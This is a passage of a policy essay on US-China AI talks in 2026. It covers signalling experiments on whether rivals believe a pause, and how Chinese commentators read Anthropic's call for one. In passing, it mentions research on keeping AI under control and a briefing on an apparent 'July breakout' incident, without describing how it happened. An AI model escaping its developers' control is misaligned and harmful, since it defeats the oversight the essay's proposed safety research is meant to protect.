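No government had made a formal conditional offer by the time American and Chinese officials prepared to discuss AI in September 2026. Bessent came closest, by accident, when he said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress notes that this could mean the United States would change its position if China did, or only that the United States would not change its position. Bessent could have made this clear by saying that the United States would pause if China did, and naming the inspections it would require.

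Chinese state television had published two conditions of its own around the same time. They were that the two sides first distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States prove any rules would bind its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center for American Progress argues that the second condition was already mostly met, because state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. That seems generous, since the audits were more than a year away and the federal government was keeping its own rules for releasing new models secret, so Chinese officials could not have checked how those rules bound anyone.

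The think tank wanted the September talks to produce five things:

- An emergency line for urgent AI safety concerns.
- A shared definition of a genuine security threat.
- A working group on pacing.
- A commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control.
- A joint statement by the two presidents.

It suggested that the United States consider publishing such research even if China did not, since Chinese developers who used it would be less likely to lose control of their models. This is close to an ideal first step for a fearful government, because it gains safety whether or not its rival reciprocates. But an ambitious government would also give up little by taking this step, so Beijing should not treat it as strong evidence of fear.

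Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The summit roughly matched this forecast, producing the incident alerts but no slowdown. Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2 October 2026), but the contacts continued into November.

The public rejection did make Chinese offers less informative, because Beijing could then have proposed a mutual pause with little fear that Washington would accept. If Beijing put the chance of acceptance at 5%, American officials who began with trust of 0.5 should have raised it only to 0.53, on the figures used earlier. Bessent's certainty that the Chinese would not pause had likewise made any American offer less informative. When two governments each say the other will refuse, both can make generous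 proposals at little risk, and neither has much reason to believe the other's.

The incident channel does not depend on that expectation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads the research centre CSET, argues that America could greatly influence China by being honest about what it has observed and how it is responding. The think tank suggested opening the talks with a technical briefing on the July breakout and letting Chinese officials ask questions. This would be the kind of small step Osgood had in mind, because Washington could give the briefing without waiting for a promise. China could reply with a frank report of an accident in one of its own laboratories.

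## Whether rivals believe the restraint they see

A frank briefing or a pause helps only if the rival believes it. The calculations so far have assumed that a rival revises its trust exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Yoder and Haynes distinguish a signal's objective credibility, the share of such signals that come from well-meaning senders, from its subjective credibility, how far observers change their minds. In an earlier example, a pause should have raised a rival's trust from 0.5 to 0.8. If Chinese officials need 0.7 before they will respond, and they move only to 0.6, the United States has given up months of its lead without getting a response.

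### A laboratory test of Kydd's model

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game for money. They held 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each and collected 8,046 observations. In each game a computer paired the players at random and gave each one the preferences of either a fearful or an ambitious government. These were the payoffs in the second round:

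| Second round | Fearful player | Ambitious player |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Player races while the other holds back | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Both race | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Player holds back while the other races | $0 | $0 |

The first-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by the stakes share, α (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2). Players knew their own type and the chance that the other player was fearful (one third, one half or two thirds). After the first round they saw what the other player had done. They then guessed the other's type, earning 50 cents if right, and said how sure they were.

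Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, reasoning that a theory that fails under good conditions is not worth testing under harder ones. According to the model, fearful players should hold back in the first round in 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. In 14 of the 18, two fearful players should always cooperate in the second round.

The players followed the pattern that Kydd predicted. Ambitious players held back much less often when α rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while fearful players held back at about the same rate up to 0.6 and less often after that. The two types behaved most differently at intermediate stakes, and pairs of fearful players cooperated most in the second round after a first round with such stakes, though still far less than the model predicts.

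| What fearful players did | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Held back in the first round, when that was the better choice | 100% | 57% |
| Both held back in the second round, with trust of 2/3 and α = 1 | 100% | 54% |
| Both held back in the second round, with trust of 1/3 and α = 0.8 or 1 | 100% | 20% to 40% |

Across all three levels of trust, the best result was just over 40%, at α = 0.6. If the main decision were a 12-month halt, α = 0.6 would correspond to a first halt of about seven months.

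The last row of the table is the most worrying for governments. In Kydd's model, low trust only means that the first step has to be smaller. Yoder and Haynes found that when trust was low, fearful players were less likely to hold back, and pairs of them were less likely to end up cooperating. They don't think this refutes the model's logic, because its range of workable steps also narrows as trust falls. But α = 0.8 and α = 1 were both inside the range for trust of one third, and most fearful pairs still failed to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes's early trials used only that level of trust and went so badly that they added the two higher levels. They did not test trust of 0.2 or 0.1, where a government would have to choose its first step much more precisely.

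Racing was often a mistake, even allowing for other players' mistakes. With trust of two thirds and α = 0.6, a fearful player could expect $0.91 from holding back in the first round and $0.65 from racing. Some players may have disliked risk, but their guesses suggest that many were also too pessimistic. When the other player held back, fearful players who had also held back raised their trust by 0.254 on average, while those who had raced raised it by 0.189. Those who had raced guessed the other's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had held back. Both groups had seen the same thing, since the two players moved at once. Practice did not noticeably change how people played.

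Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a trait of some people, not something the situation forces on everyone. If so, the result of a pause could depend on who is in charge in Beijing.

Larger steps were better evidence that a player was fearful. Fearful players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at α = 0.2 and nearly 85% at α = 2. Since about half of all players were fearful, a fearful player was roughly five and a half times as likely as an ambitious one to take the largest step. If the same ratio held between governments, seeing such a step should raise a rival's trust from 0.2 to about 0.58. That is enough for a government that needs trust of one half, but well short of the 7/8 needed by one that sees losing the race as a catastrophe.

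### What senders expect and what receivers do

A sender knows what it has given up and may assume the receiver is equally impressed. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) tested this assumption in three experiments on threats. Quek randomly gave some participants more reason to fight, and they were more likely to pay a sunk cost to show it, as signalling theory predicts. But receivers were no more likely to back down when the sender had paid than when it had not. Even a free threat made 51% of receivers back down in an online experiment and 56% in a laboratory experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

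The signal's low cost may explain part of the gap. It was 2 on a ten-point scale, which in theory was enough to separate determined senders from bluffers. In Quek's later survey, only the high sunk cost made a threat more convincing. In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, Quek described the relation between sunk cost and credibility as an S-shaped (logistic) curve, in which small costs add little credibility, somewhat larger ones add a great deal, and beyond that the gain levels off. The pattern held when Quek repeated the experiment in China.

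If the same is true of restraint, the shortest pause that should in theory convince a rival probably will not. In the earlier example, where a pause of three to six months distinguished the two kinds of government, a fearful government would do better to pause for five months than for three and a half, and it would still have a net gain if the rival responded.

Quek also suggests that spreading a cost over a long period may widen the gap between how the two sides see the signal. People tend to think about distant events in abstract terms, which makes them more optimistic. The sender may then be too confident that its signal is working, and the receiver too confident that its first opinion was right. This is a conjecture, but it is another reason to prefer a halt the government renews every month to a promise of a year's slowdown.

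A rival may also give more weight to what its own spies find than to what a leader announces. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's announcement of a naval blockade did not immediately persuade the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to back down. Quek recounts that just before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement, Soviet military intelligence reported an American order for hospitals to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev also received other alarming reports, including one that American forces had gone on higher alert, so nobody can say how much the hospital order mattered. But an order like that is convincing partly because it does not look like a message. In an AI pause, the equivalent might be cancelled chip orders or researchers moved to other work, which Chinese intelligence could discover for itself.

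### Who changes their mind

The same signal can persuade one official and leave another unmoved. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) challenged the assumption that a signal's costliness doesn't depend on how the recipient sees it. In their two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, costly signals were most likely to change the beliefs of people who needed reassurance least, so the signals drove opinion further apart. They attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's beliefs and find fault with evidence that doesn't.

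Polarisation can occur without bias. Suppose two Chinese officials agree that a fearful American government is five times as likely as an ambitious one to accept a certain pause. If Washington accepts, an official who had put the probability of a fearful government at 0.4 should raise it to 0.77, but one who had put it at 0.02 should raise it only to 0.09. The gap between them grows from 0.38 to 0.68, although both have reasoned correctly.

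The cause matters because it determines whether a longer pause would help. In the earlier example of a halt renewed every month, a fearful government was twice as likely as an ambitious one to renew it each time. An unbiased official whose trust started at 0.02 would reach 0.5 after six months. A motivated sceptic who started at the same point, but found a reason each month to treat a fearful government as only 1.2 times as likely to renew, would need 22 months. By then the United States would long since have lost an eight-month lead.

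An American government should therefore worry less about average opinion in Beijing than about the officials who can block a response. If trust rose from 0.6 to 0.88 among half of the officials there and from 0.1 to 0.12 among the other half, the average would rise from 0.35 to 0.5. A rival that needed an average of 0.5 to cooperate might seem ready, but the opponents of cooperation would hardly have moved. The pause might still help if it strengthened the officials who already wanted one. Kertzer and colleagues draw the lesson that a sender needs to know something about the receiver's outlook.

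Governments also make such judgments in groups. In another experiment, Kertzer and co-authors found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less in response to new information. In a small group, first impressions may therefore matter more than any later signal. The GRIT experiments seem more hopeful, since groups cooperated as readily as individuals when they faced a clear programme of conciliation. Both findings can hold because a group can respond to incentives without changing its opinion of the other side.

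### What these experiments can show about governments

The Purdue players knew the payoffs and the exact chance that their opponent was fearful, so confusion about the stakes can't easily explain why so many failed to cooperate. Governments would know far less, and they have more at risk than a laboratory can reproduce. A player who held back while the other raced in the second round lost 33 cents compared with a mutual race, and then met a new opponent. A government that held back might lose its lead and have to keep dealing with the same rival.

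Yoder and Haynes expect the direction of their results to hold for officials, who should follow the model more closely than students if they are more experienced and more rational. Officials might therefore cooperate more than the students, whose rates of cooperation were low. An earlier study they cite found that military officers and undergraduates made different choices and gathered information differently. But experience could also reduce cooperation, because an official who has spent 20 years studying American attempts to contain China has more reasons to doubt a pause than a student has to doubt an anonymous opponent.

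Another weakness of surveys is that respondents lose nothing by being wrong. In survey experiments, people rated threats as more credible when the sender had sunk costs, but receivers in Quek's paid games did not act on sunk costs. The difference in price may explain this, or people may say a sacrifice impresses them and then ignore it when their own money is at stake. Some evidence suggests that ordinary respondents are a fair guide to leaders. Quek cites a 2018 study by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in which very senior elites responded to costly signals much as a national sample did. That study, like most of Quek's own experiments, concerned threats.

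Few historical cases are available to check the laboratory results against. *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?* (2024) reviews the examples that international relations scholars usually give of states sinking costs to show determination, and finds almost no clear-cut ones. A government that paused its AI research mainly to prove its fear would have hardly any precedent, and its rival would have little experience interpreting such a signal.

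### How Chinese commentators read the calls of 2026

Chinese commentary on American proposals to slow down is the closest evidence of how a rival would respond to restraint, although it concerns proposals rather than actual restraint. Qi reported the general charge of containment in the Global Times on 16 September, and individual experts gave other explanations. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, said that American firms were nervous about how quickly Chinese models were improving, and predicted, "No company will actually slow down." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not produced an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, thought that Americans expected others to treat them as they would treat others. If Zhou is right, American fear of a Chinese lead is evidence of American ambitions.

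Five researchers at Fudan University had published a more detailed reading on 17 June, 13 days after Anthropic called for a coordinated pause. Their paper, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), focuses on the timing. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares three days before the call, and had just raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. Five days after the call, it released two new models. Amodei had not signed a 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. The researchers suggest that a reputation for safety raises the company's value, and that its figures on how much code Claude writes advertise its technology to investors as well as warn the public.

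They also argue, as Anthropic itself had, that a pause would be hard to verify. Thousands of start-ups and open-source developers would be outside any agreement, and several generations of models could appear while governments were still negotiating. These objections would apply whether or not Anthropic was sincere.

The Fudan researchers did have one costly action to interpret, Anthropic's refusal in early 2026 to let the US Department of Defense remove its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The president then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year. The researchers saw the refusal as part of the company's brand and pointed out that the two bans mainly protect Americans. Their reading is reasonable, since the company's valuation approached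 $1 trillion within about three months and the dispute had nothing to do with the pace of research. But it shows how easily an observer can attribute even a large sacrifice to self-interest.

The Fudan researchers drew much of their case from Americans. They repeated David Sacks's charge that the company wanted rules that favoured it, and quoted Sam Altman, who had called its approach "fear-based marketing". An American president who ordered a slowdown would face the same problem, because Chinese officials could read the president's domestic critics claiming that the policy had a hidden motive.

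The American government had also given Chinese readers an example of a different kind of limit. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, and the company withdrew the models from all customers. The Fudan researchers ended by joking that Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have read the pause proposal and decided to act on it. The order restricted who could use the models without slowing research, so it fitted the suspicion that American safety measures were aimed at foreigners.

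No government had limited its AI research when these commentators commented, so they were responding only to words, and their disbelief was reasonable. Their reactions show which explanations a real limit would have to overcome, mainly that America wants to freeze its lead and that its companies want to please investors. A government halt would answer the second charge better than a company's pause, because governments do not sell shares.

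Ma's prediction has already failed in one small case, Anthropic's delay in November. A government halt covering all American companies for several months would be much harder to explain away.
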